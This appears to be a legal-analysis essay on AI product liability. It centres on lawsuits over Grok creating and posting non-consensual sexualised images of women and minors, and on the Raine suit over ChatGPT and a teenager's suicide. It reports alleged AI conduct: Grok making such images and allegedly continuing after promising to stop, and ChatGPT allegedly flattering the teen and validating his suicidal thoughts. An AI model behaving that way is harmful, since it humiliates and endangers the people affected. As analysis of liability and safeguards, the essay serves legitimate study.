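xAI launched Grok in November 2023 as a text chatbot that would "answer spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". During 2024 it began letting paying subscribers to X tag Grok in a post and have it create or edit a picture. A separate product, Grok Imagine, followed on 4 August 2025 and made videos as well as images. It had a "spicy" setting, which an xAI employee had already announced "can do nudity", according to Berger Montague's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed by a law firm for a woman whose photograph Grok had altered. That same month a reporter asked Imagine for pictures of Taylor Swift without requesting nudity, and it produced topless videos of her.

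Musk promoted Imagine himself. The day before the launch, he posted a video of a nearly nude woman, according to the *Class Action Complaint* (2026) that another law firm, Lieff Cabraser, filed for three teenagers. A week after the launch, he defended the spicy setting by comparing it to the contest between the VHS and Betamax videotape formats, apparently a reference to VHS having offered more pornography. An October press release described the setting as "for creators exploring edgier, more visually daring narratives".

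On 24 December 2025 X opened the tagging feature to everyone. A week later Musk asked Grok for a picture of himself in a bikini, and Lieff Cabraser alleges that requests for sexualised pictures of other people rose sharply after that. On 1 January a member of xAI's technical staff replied to a user who had pointed out that Grok was altering photographs of children, and the next day Musk joked about the trend.

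xAI limited the tagging feature to paying subscribers on 8 January, and Grok began answering other users with a link to buy a subscription. On 15 January the company went further. Dey (2026), in *Tennessee Minors Sue Musk’s XAI, Alleging Grok Generated Sexual Images of Them*, gives xAI's account: nobody could use Grok any longer to edit pictures of real people in revealing clothes, and it would not generate new pictures of people dressed that way in places where the law forbids them. Berger Montague contends that the policy applied only in some places and changed nothing in the United States.

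Outside tests suggest the block was at best incomplete for a while. Baldocchi's *Defective by Design* reports that the Associated Press could still produce such images from a free account in California after xAI's announcements, and The Verge found in March that users could still manipulate photographs on X.

xAI's rules for its customers were stricter than its instructions to Grok. Throughout this period its acceptable use policy prohibited depicting real people in a pornographic manner, though this arguably did not cover much of what users were doing, since a bikini picture may not be pornographic. X also warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploaded it. But in its published standing instructions to the model, xAI set "no restrictions on adult sexual content" unless other instructions imposed them. It prohibited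 child sexual abuse material while also telling the model to assume good intent.

This is better evidence of an invitation than most plaintiffs have, though it doesn't fit the January injuries perfectly. The spicy setting was part of Imagine, while most of the plaintiffs in the January class action complain about the tagging feature on X. xAI advertised nudity, but not nudity without consent, and Musk's bikini picture was of himself. The Taylor Swift videos are worse for the company. The press had reported on them by August 2025, and they showed that a preset would undress a real woman whom the user had only named, so xAI could hardly call the misuse unforeseeable after that.

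### How many images

The *New York Times* reviewed more than 4.4 million images that Grok posted to X over nine days. It conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or about 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that about 3 million of 4.6 million images from the eleven days between 29 December and 8 January were sexualised, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group used a random sample of 200,000 images, according to Lieff Cabraser, and a statistical model, according to Berger Montague.

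With a sample that large, chance hardly affects the total. The definition of "sexualised" matters much more. The campaign group also counted men and children, whom the *Times* figure leaves out. Neither number is a count of victims, because one person can appear in hundreds of pictures and some of the people depicted had agreed to it. Baldocchi cites the detection company Copyleaks, which believes the trend began with adult performers requesting sexual images of themselves.

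The researcher Genevieve Oh measured Grok's hourly output. Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) lists her figures, which a more recent complaint cites. Over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January, Grok made about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour. After the restriction to subscribers, it was still making more than 1,500 harmful images an hour. At face value, that is a fall of more than three quarters, which appears to conflict with Berger Montague's allegation that requests "did not slow down". But Oh's first figure covers a single day, and the two figures may count different kinds of images.

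The least reliable figure concerns the Imagine app. A researcher who reviewed 800 archived links thought slightly under 10% of the images appeared to include child sexual abuse material. Archived links are not a random sample, so the percentage is weak evidence about the app's output as a whole, though even a few dozen such images would be very serious.

Even the lowest of these estimates would put xAI on notice, so the differences between them matter less for the question of defect than for the size of a class and the amount of damages.

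### The lawsuits

Ashley St. Clair, a political influencer who has a child with Musk, sued in New York on 15 January 2026. She alleges that Grok altered photographs of her, including some from her childhood, into sexual images, promised to stop when she asked, and then made many more. Her amended complaint of 3 February has twelve claims, listed in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Elon Musk’s xAI sued again* (2026), and they include defects in design, manufacturing and warnings. xAI moved the case to federal court and sued her in Texas, arguing that her user agreement did not let her sue in New York. In August it was still asking the Texas court to keep that suit alive, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*. (The next section covers the dispute over this clause.)

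The class action that Berger Montague filed on 23 January began with one woman from South Carolina. She posted a fully clothed photograph of herself on 2 January, and the next morning she found that Grok had publicly posted a version showing her in a revealing bikini, with nothing to mark it as fake. X at first refused to remove the image, then took it down on the third day, after more than a hundred people had seen it. She alleges severe distress and about five hours of lost work.

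Her complaint describes a design defect with four parts: Grok had no safeguard against sexualising images of people without their consent, its process created such images, it also published them, and it could not delete its own posts when the person shown asked it to. The complaint also alleges a manufacturing defect as a fallback, which looks weak because Grok seems to have treated everyone's photographs alike.

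xAI's press office replied to a request for comment with an automatic email that read "Legacy Media Lies", according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026). In court the company has fought over procedure. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit Over Deepfake* reports that xAI, renamed SpaceXAI in July, wanted to move the case to Texas, pause it during related criminal proceedings and make the plaintiffs, by then four, use their real names. The judge let them keep their pseudonyms. On 28 September he also refused to pause or transfer the case, a ruling reported in Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Neither decision concerned whether Grok was defective.

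Lieff Cabraser filed the action for minors on 16 March. The plaintiffs allege that someone the first plaintiff knew used school and family photographs of three Tennessee girls to make sexual images and videos, then traded them online for images of other children. The alleged defect is that Grok let users make such material at all. According to the firm's announcement, one of the girls has recurring nightmares and another cannot sleep without medical help. xAI did not immediately respond to Reuters.

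The culprit used another company's app, which allegedly ran on a model licensed from xAI and on xAI's servers. In July the plaintiffs added Stability AI, which makes the Stable Diffusion image generator, as a defendant, alleging that the same app relied on its tools. Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026), an NPR story, reports Stability's reply that it has "robust safeguards" and that any suggestion it neglects safety is wrong. The amendment raises a problem of factual cause, because if the app could use more than one model, the girls will have to show which one made their pictures.

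Two more plaintiffs joined at the same time. One, a woman in Wyoming, alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 sexual images and videos from one photograph of her at about age eleven. She also alleges that xAI sent a single report to the national clearinghouse for such material and withheld his IP address. The second allegation concerns what xAI did after the images existed, so it supports a negligence claim better than a design claim.

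Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, founder of the website MuslimGirl.com, filed the newest of these suits on 18 November. She alleges that Grok posted sexualised pictures of her, some with her hijab removed. When she reported them, X allegedly hid them from her but left them visible to everyone else. She pleads defective design, failure to warn and five other claims, and says she never had an account with xAI or agreed to its terms.

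Regulators acted at about the same time as the first plaintiffs. In January, California's attorney general opened an investigation and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter, and 35 attorneys general jointly demanded changes. The European Union opened formal proceedings on 26 January, and Ireland's data protection authority followed on 17 February. Canada and Japan were also investigating, and Indonesia, Malaysia and the UK were among the countries that opened inquiries or imposed temporary bans. xAI is challenging Minnesota's ban on undressing tools. Klasfeld (2026) reported in *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban* that the company did not dispute the state's interest in curbing such images.

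### What a safer Grok would have looked like

Under the risk-utility test, much depends on which change to Grok the plaintiffs propose. The obvious one is to refuse edits that remove or shrink a real person's clothing. A company can do this by screening the request, checking the finished picture before anyone sees it, or both. Al-Khatahtbeh wants the court to order xAI to do both. Such a block would still let people generate fictional adults and would have prevented most of the pictures in these lawsuits.

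Consent checks are more ambitious. X knows which account posted a photograph, so it could ask the owner of that account before letting Grok alter it. That would probably have protected the woman from South Carolina, but it would not have helped the girls in Tennessee, because their abuser supplied the photographs. A check that covered such cases would have to establish who is in the picture and whether they agree, which is intrusive and difficult.

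Restricting the tool to paying customers, as xAI did on 8 January, is easy and may have reduced the number of images considerably. But it is badly targeted, because it blocks harmless free uses, such as brightening a holiday photograph, and still lets anyone who pays use the tool to undress real people.

Some of the proposed changes would limit the damage from a picture without stopping Grok from making it. Grok could have shown its edits only to the person who asked, deleted its posts when the victim complained, or labelled them as edited. The woman from South Carolina feared that her colleagues would think she had taken the bikini picture herself. A clear label would have addressed that fear, though not her disgust at the picture.

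Both law firms also fault xAI for too little "red teaming", which means paying outsiders to try to defeat a model's safeguards before release. Red teaming is a way of finding defects, so failing to do enough of it fits a negligence claim better than a claim about the design itself.

Lieff Cabraser goes further and argues that a model able to make sexual images of adults cannot be prevented from making them of children. If so, the only safe design is one that makes no sexual images of anybody. This could be technically right, but it makes the plaintiffs' case harder than it has to be, because xAI would have to give up a lawful feature that it sells. In each plaintiff's case, somebody started from a photograph of a real girl. A block on sexual edits of real people's photographs would have covered all of these cases while restricting other users much less.

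### A worked comparison

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an image editor receives 100,000 requests a day to alter photographs of real people. In 2,000 of them the user wants to undress someone without their consent, and the other 98,000 are lawful. A clothing filter blocks 90% of the abusive requests and wrongly refuses 1% of the lawful ones, such as a swimwear shop's request to change the colour of a bikini. Each day it stops 1,800 abusive pictures and 980 lawful edits.

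Nobody has to put a price on humiliation to judge this filter. Leaving aside its running costs, it fails the test only if losing a lawful edit is nearly twice as bad as having a stranger publish a fake nude of you. Stricter safeguards are harder to justify, because each one has to earn its keep over the one before it:

| Invented safeguard | Abusive edits blocked, of 2,000 | Lawful edits refused, of 98,000 | Extra lawful edits lost per extra abusive edit blocked |
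|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing filter | 1,800 | 980 | About 0.5 |
| Filter plus consent check | 1,960 | 9,800 | About 55 |
| No edits of real people at all | 2,000 | 98,000 | About 2,200 |

The consent check looks reasonable compared with no safeguard, since it loses only five lawful edits for each abusive one it blocks, but it loses 55 for each additional abusive edit blocked when compared with the clothing filter. A defendant that already has a decent filter can fairly insist on the second comparison. xAI's position in early January was weaker, because the plaintiffs allege that it had no effective filter of this kind.

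The result also depends on how common the abuse is. If only 20 of the 100,000 requests were abusive, the same clothing filter would stop 18 of them and refuse about 1,000 lawful edits, or roughly 56 for each abusive picture it stopped. The filter might still be worthwhile, since victims cannot recall a picture from the internet and the customers it wrongly refuses can try again, but reasonable jurors could disagree. Grok produced millions of sexualised images in under two weeks in early January, so it is hard to believe that abuse there was nearly that rare.

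Some people blocked by the filter will use another tool instead. If half of them did, the filter would prevent 900 abusive pictures while still blocking the same 980 lawful edits, and the case for it would be weaker. xAI could make this argument about any safeguard. One answer comes from the plaintiffs' lawyer Annika Martin, who says investigators told the woman in Wyoming that her stepfather used Grok because it was more responsive to his requests than other models.

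### Competitors' safeguards and xAI's later fixes

Both complaints describe safeguards as the industry standard. Berger Montague alleges that Google and OpenAI remove sexual and abusive material from their training data, and that other companies screen requests and check the finished pictures. But NPR found that in 2025 Google, OpenAI and xAI all updated their image tools in ways that let users strip people down to bikinis. When NPR tested the chatbots in July 2026, Google's and OpenAI's refused such a request, and the free version of Grok returned an error.

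The plaintiffs probably don't need to prove that every serious competitor had solved the problem by December 2025, which may be hard to do. A design can be feasible before it is customary, and the refusals in July show that companies of this size can build a block that works at least on simple requests.

Stability's experience shows how a broader safeguard can make a model less useful. In 2022 the company filtered sexual material out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2. Users objected, one calling it "censorship", and researchers later found that this version was much less popular than those before and after it. Martin says that Stability dropped the restriction because nobody wanted to use the model. If so, some of that lost popularity would count as lost usefulness under the test. A court should consider that an artist who draws nude figures had a worse tool, but not that a man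 could no longer make the pictures he wanted of a classmate. Stability also releases its models for anyone to download, so users can remove a filter added afterwards, and the company normally cannot see what they request. Changing the training data may therefore be one of the few safeguards it has. xAI can use narrower safeguards because it runs Grok on its own servers.

The best evidence that xAI could have blocked these edits is that it announced a block on 15 January, 22 days after opening the feature to everyone. Berger Montague alleges that the block worked in the United Kingdom but not in the United States. If true, this would strengthen the point, because a filter that works in one country can presumably work in another.

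It is less certain that a jury will hear about the block. A federal rule, which also came up with Snapchat's speed filter, excludes some evidence of later fixes. If xAI concedes that it could have blocked these edits in December, the rule may keep the January announcement from the jury, but xAI gives up one of its better defences. If xAI denies that it could have blocked them, the plaintiffs can ask to show jurors the announcement. The plaintiffs can more easily use competitors' safeguards as evidence, because courts generally apply the rule only to the defendant's own fixes.

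Whether the exclusion applies also depends on the date of each injury. The block was a later fix for someone whose picture Grok altered on 3 January, but it was already in place for a person whose picture Grok altered in February, so the exclusion does not apply to her claim. She could argue that xAI knew about the danger, tried to remove it and did the job badly. xAI would answer, correctly, that no filter is perfect, but the test is only whether a better one was reasonably available.

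### Harm, bystanders and deliberate misuse

On design alone, the plaintiffs have a strong case if they can prove what they allege. The clothing filter was a modest change that would have blocked few lawful uses, and the danger was public knowledge. Their case is weaker on other issues, most of all the kind of harm they suffered.

Berger Montague lists lost time, reputational harm, emotional distress, harassment and loss of privacy. None of these is a physical injury, so the plaintiffs face the same problem as the imaginary colleague. A judge could dismiss the product claims for this reason without considering whether a filter was feasible. The girl who cannot sleep without medical help may have a stronger claim, since some states more readily compensate distress that makes a person ill.

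This is one reason the plaintiffs have added other claims. Al-Khatahtbeh's first claim uses a California statute on sexually explicit digital images, under which she seeks between $1,500 and $50,000 for each violation, and up to $250,000 if there was malice. The minors rely on a federal statute on child sexual abuse material, and Yona reports in *Tennessee Teens Bring Class-Action Suit Against Elon Musk and xAI* that they ask for $150,000 per victim for each violation. These claims fit the injury much better, but they cover knowing or intentional conduct. A product claim doesn't require the plaintiff to prove what xAI knew or intended, but it faces the problem of physical harm.

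It is a smaller obstacle that the victims were outsiders. None of them asked for the pictures, and the girls in Tennessee had no dealings with xAI, but the Georgia driver whom a Snapchat user hit was also an outsider, as were the couple beside the parked Tahoe in *Benavides*. The women on X also have an argument under the consumer-expectations test that the imaginary colleague lacks, because they used the service into which xAI had built Grok. A woman who posts a photo of herself in a coat does not expect the platform's chatbot to reply with a picture of her in her underwear.

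The users who requested these pictures acted deliberately, and xAI will blame them. X warned that they would face the same consequences as people who upload illegal content, which treats Grok as something like a camera or a photocopier. The plaintiffs answer that the users only asked for the pictures. In Al-Khatahtbeh's words, a prompt "is a request for material; it is not the material itself". The photocopier analogy also fits the tagging feature poorly, because Grok published the picture as well as making it, whereas the customer in the imaginary case had to send the fake nude round the office himself.

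This point is harder for the minors to use, because their pictures came from a private app and the men who made them also distributed them. If the allegations are true, xAI's part was to run the model on its servers and return the results to someone who intended to commit a crime.

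## Can terms of use that forbid an activity protect the company?

Terms of use can help a company in court, mostly by determining which court hears the case. A ban on the harmful activity helps much less, and it can help the plaintiff prove that the company foresaw the danger. OpenAI has already cited its rules against using ChatGPT for self-harm in its defense against the parents of a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide, and it blames his death wholly or partly on his misuse. When xAI blames Grok's users for the pictures they requested, it will probably add that its policy prohibited pornographic depictions of real people.

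### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a high-school student in California, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for help with schoolwork. Over the next few months he told it about his anxiety and then about thoughts of suicide. He died on 11 April 2025. In August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco.

The *First Amended Complaint* (2025), which Jay Edelson and other lawyers filed for the parents, has seven claims. Four are for defective design and failure to warn, each brought in both strict liability and negligence. The design claims concern GPT-4o, the model Adam used. It remembered personal details, imitated human warmth, flattered users and kept conversations going, and the parents allege that OpenAI chose these features to make people dependent on it. They say it drew Adam away from his family, validated his darkest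 thoughts and gave him information about methods. According to O'Neill and Damsky's *Testing The Boundaries Of Product Liability For AI Products* (2025), the parents argue that the design made this outcome reasonably foreseeable and that the lack of effective safeguards was a defect. The warning claims are that OpenAI failed to tell users about these risks.

The parents also say OpenAI changed its instructions to the model. In 2022 ChatGPT refused to discuss self-harm. On 8 May 2024, five days before GPT-4o launched, OpenAI allegedly told the model to give users who brought up self-harm a space to feel heard and never to change the subject or quit the conversation, but also not to encourage or enable self-harm. On 12 February 2025 it allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and instead told the model to "take extra care in risky situations". Adam's use rose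 from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April.

OpenAI may have had good reasons for some of this, because a flat refusal may be a bad response to someone in distress, and it could reasonably have wanted ChatGPT to keep talking to people who had nobody else. The parents' stronger argument is that OpenAI's systems allegedly tracked Adam's decline for months and never stopped the conversations.

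### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer, which responds to the allegations and lists its defences, on 25 November 2025. TechSpot's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* quotes a passage in which the company attributed the harm, "in whole or in part", to Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". OpenAI cited its ban on seeking advice about self-harm and a clause in which users agree not to rely on the output as their only source of truth.

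OpenAI also denied that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), it said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts going back years before he used it. OpenAI also said he told the chatbot that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the original complaint quoted selected portions of the chats and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal.

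OpenAI's denial of causation doesn't depend on its terms, which matter only if ChatGPT contributed to Adam's death. If he would have died whatever ChatGPT wrote, his parents lose even if OpenAI had no rule about self-harm. The string of adjectives also deserves little weight, because lawyers list every defence they can think of in an answer for fear of losing the ones they leave out. Still, it is odd for OpenAI to call a use unforeseeable when it had prohibited that use in writing.

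Edelson replied that OpenAI was accusing Adam of breaking its terms by using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (quoted in Carrier Management, 2025). OpenAI's rules for users prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm, but if the complaint is accurate, its instructions to the model no longer listed self-harm as a disallowed subject. xAI had the same mismatch between its rules for customers and its instructions to Grok.

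No court appears to have ruled on the misuse defence. In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy grouped *Raine* with eleven other suits against OpenAI, which the company wanted and the Raines opposed. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) also paused all twelve until a judge was assigned to run them together. The court had not resolved duty, defect or causation as of early 2026, according to an article on Mondaq, a site that republishes law-firm commentary. The group had grown to 33 suits by 1 December, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The same day, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) described the families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

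### Defining the intended use, and warning against others

A company can use its terms to define what a product is for, but its stated intention rarely settles whether it is liable. OpenAI can truthfully say that it never intended anyone to use ChatGPT for self-harm, but since the furniture-polish and speeding cases, most courts have asked what uses the maker could foresee. OpenAI's ban on that use may also cover less than it seems to. Someone who tells a chatbot that life feels meaningless is not using it for suicide, and much of the Raines' complaint is about how ChatGPT responded to messages like that.

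Terms can also serve as a warning, but a prohibition makes a poor one. A user who reads a rule against using ChatGPT for self-harm learns that OpenAI disapproves of it, but neither he nor his parents learn that months of conversation with an agreeable machine might deepen his despair, which is the danger the Raines allege. A policy page that most users have never opened would also be hard to defend as a warning under *Spruill*, the furniture-polish case.

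The clause telling users not to rely on ChatGPT as a sole source of truth warns about factual errors, which are not the Raines' main complaint. It has been more useful to OpenAI in a defamation case. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued in Georgia after ChatGPT invented a legal complaint against him, and OpenAI replied that its terms told users the system "hallucinates" facts. A judge let the case proceed in January 2024, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2024), but in May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI, partly because of its warnings. Such warnings matter in defamation because a reader who knows that a program makes things up is less likely to believe what it writes about somebody.

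### Waiving liability

A company might instead write into its terms that users give up the right to sue, but this mostly fails for injuries from products. Under Section 18 of the Third Restatement's volume on products, disclaimers, waivers and similar contract terms do not bar or reduce an otherwise valid personal injury claim against the seller of a new product. The reasoning is that ordinary buyers lack the information and bargaining power to bargain fairly over their safety. A comment to the section leaves open whether well-informed buyers with real bargaining power could agree to limit a seller's liability, but ordinary ChatGPT users don't negotiate its terms.

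Section 18 covers only harm to persons, however, so a business that loses money because of a chatbot's mistake may well be bound by the terms it signed. It also covers only products, and National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) points out that OpenAI's filings describe ChatGPT as "a software-based service". If a court agrees, Section 18 would not help the family, and the state's general law on waivers would apply. Many states enforce a clear waiver of ordinary negligence, such as the form people sign before skydiving, but usually not one that covers gross negligence or deliberate harm. Later sections cover whether AI is a product and bills that would ban such waivers.

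Children have additional protection because California generally lets a minor cancel a contract before turning eighteen or within a reasonable time afterwards. If the minor dies in that period, the heirs or the estate's representative can cancel it. So even a perfectly drafted waiver could easily fail against the Raines. Some courts have refused to let minors reject an inconvenient clause while they keep using the service, but that objection doesn't apply when the child has died.

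People who never agreed to the terms are in the best position, because a contract ordinarily binds only those who enter into it. The colleague in the image-editor example has waived nothing, and neither has Al-Khatahtbeh, if she never accepted xAI's terms. The family of an adult user who dies is less secure, because in some states a valid waiver by the user also defeats the relatives' claim for wrongful death.

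### Reducing damages for the user's own fault

Breaking the terms of use may be evidence that a user was careless, which can reduce the award in states that compare the parties' fault. If a jury values a loss at $5 million and assigns 20% of the fault to the user, the company owes at most $4 million. Because breaking a contract is not the same as being careless, the jury still has to decide whether the user took reasonable care for his own safety. It compares a child with other children of similar age and experience.

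The idea of carelessness also fits suicide badly, because a suicidal person's state of mind is the danger that the safeguards exist to address. Hospitals have argued that patients who harmed themselves were partly at fault, and some courts have refused to reduce the damages when the hospital's job was to prevent that harm. ChatGPT is not a hospital and Adam was not its patient, but the comparison is more plausible if OpenAI did tell its model to stay with people in crisis.

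The customer's fault can also reduce what the company owes an outsider. The colleague did nothing wrong, but the company could ask the jury to assign most of the blame to the customer. In some states the company would then pay only its own share, as Tesla owed only a third of the compensation in *Benavides*. A ban that the customer knowingly broke would support the company's argument, and this may be the most useful thing a ban can do when the person suing never saw it.

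### Choosing the court

Companies can use their terms to choose where users may sue. Since November 2024, X has directed its users to sue in a federal district in northern Texas that does not include its headquarters in Bastrop. Goldman, quoted by KQED, calls this a form of "judge shopping".

The clause became important in the California class action over Grok's edited photographs. xAI said that the three plaintiffs who use X had each clicked "Got it" twice on a notice of updated terms and had kept using their accounts through June 2026, which the terms treat as consent. It added that three judges in the same district had already enforced the clause. The plaintiffs' lawyers answered that xAI had not shown the court what either sign-up screen looked like or said which one each plaintiff had used. They also objected that X had revised the terms during the lawsuit. One plaintiff had opened his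 account in March 2009, when the terms did not yet bind users to future versions.

The fourth plaintiff says that her father used Grok to turn pictures of her as a minor into sexual images, and she learned of his arrest in February. Nobody alleges that she uses X, so on ordinary contract principles she can't have agreed to sue in Texas. In September, Judge Casey Pitts kept the whole case in California. xAI's Texas suit against Ashley St. Clair also relies on her user agreement.

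Goldman says that courts are inconsistent about whether updated terms bind people, and that the details of the interface matter "a ton". The two sides have therefore spent months arguing about a button. Neither the button nor the 2009 account affects whether Grok was defective or who was to blame for the pictures.

Where the case is heard can still affect the result. In *Atlantic Marine* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court held that federal courts should normally enforce a valid forum clause, and that the court receiving the case then uses the rules of the state where it sits to decide which state's law applies. Texas requires the plaintiff in a design case to prove that a safer alternative existed, while California, under the jury instruction described earlier, can require the defendant to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. A Texas court might still choose California law,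 but xAI would have a better chance of avoiding it there.

Arbitration clauses replace the judge and jury with a private decision-maker, whose ruling the loser can seldom appeal. The privacy of arbitration may matter as much as the ruling to a company worried about exposing its internal documents. Federal law generally favours enforcing these clauses, but courts sometimes refuse. According to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*, a federal judge in California would not let Microsoft send an antitrust dispute with ChatGPT users to arbitration.

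### When a ban helps the plaintiff

A company that forbids a use has usually thought of it, so its usage policy gives plaintiffs evidence of foreseeability that they can get before suing, without waiting for the company's internal emails. In *Raine*, the ban on self-harm largely rebuts the claim that this kind of use was unforeseeable. The alleged instruction of May 2024 is stronger evidence, because it would show that OpenAI decided how its model should handle such conversations almost a year before Adam died.

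However, a ban proves only that the company foresaw a kind of misuse. AI companies prohibit many uses, from fraud to weapons, so the plaintiff needs other evidence to show how often a particular misuse happens, whether anyone could have prevented it, or whether a particular user was dangerous or in danger.

Published reports can help show how often a use occurs. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people using ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The families' lawyers say ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users that August, which would put the number at roughly a million people a week. Safety tests can show that a company knew its safeguards were failing, and under what conditions. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Both statements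 came after Adam's death, so they do not prove what the company knew when he was alive, though the tests behind them might. Plaintiffs suing over a death in 2026 could use the statements themselves.

Enforcement records are the most powerful evidence, because they can show what a company knew about one person. The Raines allege that OpenAI's monitoring flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by Adam, and that ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. An automatic flag does not mean an employee read the chat. But if the flags existed, OpenAI cannot use the same defence in *Raine* as in a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, which the next section discusses. In that suit, it says it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's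 Crimes*.

Records can also settle a dispute over when the company found out. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI said it had suspended his account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation. Edelson, who is also her lawyer, said the company had refused to act for months. The judge kept the account blocked and ordered OpenAI to hand over the man's chat logs within days, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

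Companies can fairly reply that bans and enforcement are evidence of reasonable care. A company with no rules and no monitoring would surely look worse. If every prohibition counted against the company that wrote it, lawyers would advise their clients to prohibit less and, more worryingly, to monitor less. OpenAI can add that ChatGPT told Adam more than 100 times to seek help, which suggests that the company cares what happens to its users.

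A jury can treat a ban both as proof that the company foresaw the danger and as one of the precautions it took, then decide whether the precautions were enough. Ignoring a danger doesn't protect a company, because negligence also covers what it should have known. How much a ban counts as a precaution depends on what happens when somebody breaks it. Tesla's rule against inattentive driving did little good in *Benavides*, because the driver could turn Autopilot back on after every lockout. If both sides' numbers in *Raine* are right, OpenAI's systems repeatedly detected the danger, and the jury would have to decide whether advising the user to get help was still a reasonable response by the hundredth time.

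Even diligent enforcement of the terms matters less to the strict liability claims, which concern the product itself. A safeguard built into ChatGPT counts as part of its design, while a prohibition in the terms does not stop the model from doing anything.

### Public promises of safety

Nine states are now suing OpenAI over what it told the public about safety. Florida sued in June 2026. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October with separate suits that share lawyers and long identical passages. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main accusation as making unfounded claims of safety about harmful products, with a particular focus on assurances to parents.

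The eight states allege harms including encouragement of suicide and violence, dangerous medical advice and the feeding of delusions. They say that whistleblowers and other internal critics had put OpenAI on notice, and that users could easily get round some of its safeguards. They also say the app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+, and an unfulfilled pledge to spend more computing power on safety research, helped make it look safer than it was. A secondary claim concerns the collection of children's data. The Florida Attorney General also named Altman as a defendant, alleging that he personally directed ChatGPT's design and safety policies. These are all allegations, and OpenAI says it has safeguards to help people, especially teenagers, in sensitive conversations and keeps improving them.

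A claim about deceptive assurances avoids some of the difficulties in *Raine*. It depends mainly on whether the company's statements misled people, so a state may not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death, and a user's misuse is not a complete defense. Evidence of foresight also matters here, but for a different reason. The more OpenAI knew about a risk, the worse a reassuring statement about that risk looks.

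OpenAI could reply that it told users in its terms that the output might be wrong and that some uses were forbidden. If people actually saw the disclaimer, that is a fair answer to the states' complaint that OpenAI called ChatGPT reliable, but it is a poor one to a parent who trusted an age rating in an app store, because consumer-protection law generally doesn't let a company correct a misleading headline claim in the small print.

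## Is the company responsible when a user commits a crime against someone else?

When a customer hurts somebody on purpose, the supplier can argue that the customer alone chose to do it. This argument often succeeds, but American courts have limited it. A claim against the supplier can survive if the risk of such a crime was part of what made the supplier's conduct careless, or if the supplier had reason to think that customer was dangerous. OpenAI faces suits that raise both possibilities, over shootings in Florida and British Columbia, a killing in Connecticut and an alleged murder plan in North Carolina.

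### When a crime breaks the chain of causation

In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad Co.* (1910), a railway tank car had derailed in Louisville and spilled petrol. A man named Duerr struck a match, and the explosion injured the plaintiff. Duerr said he was lighting a cigar, but there was evidence that he had meant to start a fire. Kentucky's highest court held that the railway could be liable if Duerr had only been careless, but not if he had acted maliciously, because the railway had no reason to expect arson. Lawyers use the term "superseding cause" for a later act that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability.

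In *Hines v. Garrett* (1921), a train carried an eighteen-year-old woman past her stop, and the conductor told her to walk back along the line, through a place where tramps gathered. Two men raped her. Virginia's high court held that their crimes did not excuse the railway, because the risk of an attack was the main reason it was careless to leave her there.

The Third Restatement follows the reasoning in *Hines*. Under Section 19 of its volume on physical and emotional harm, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably combines with someone else's misconduct or makes that misconduct possible. Section 34, on scope of liability, provides that if another person's independent act also caused the harm, the defendant is liable only for harm that came from the risks that made its own conduct wrongful. Whether the other person acted criminally is relevant but not decisive.

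A filter that stops an image editor from undressing real people is meant to stop customers like the one who humiliated his colleague. If the company was careless to leave it out, his deliberate act was the risk it ignored, so it is hard to call the act a superseding cause. The women suing over Grok can argue the same. But suppose the customer had used the editor only to sharpen a holiday photograph, worked out from it where the colleague was staying, and broken into her room. Burglary was not one of the risks that made leaving out the filter careless, so under Section 34 the company would not be liable for the break-in.

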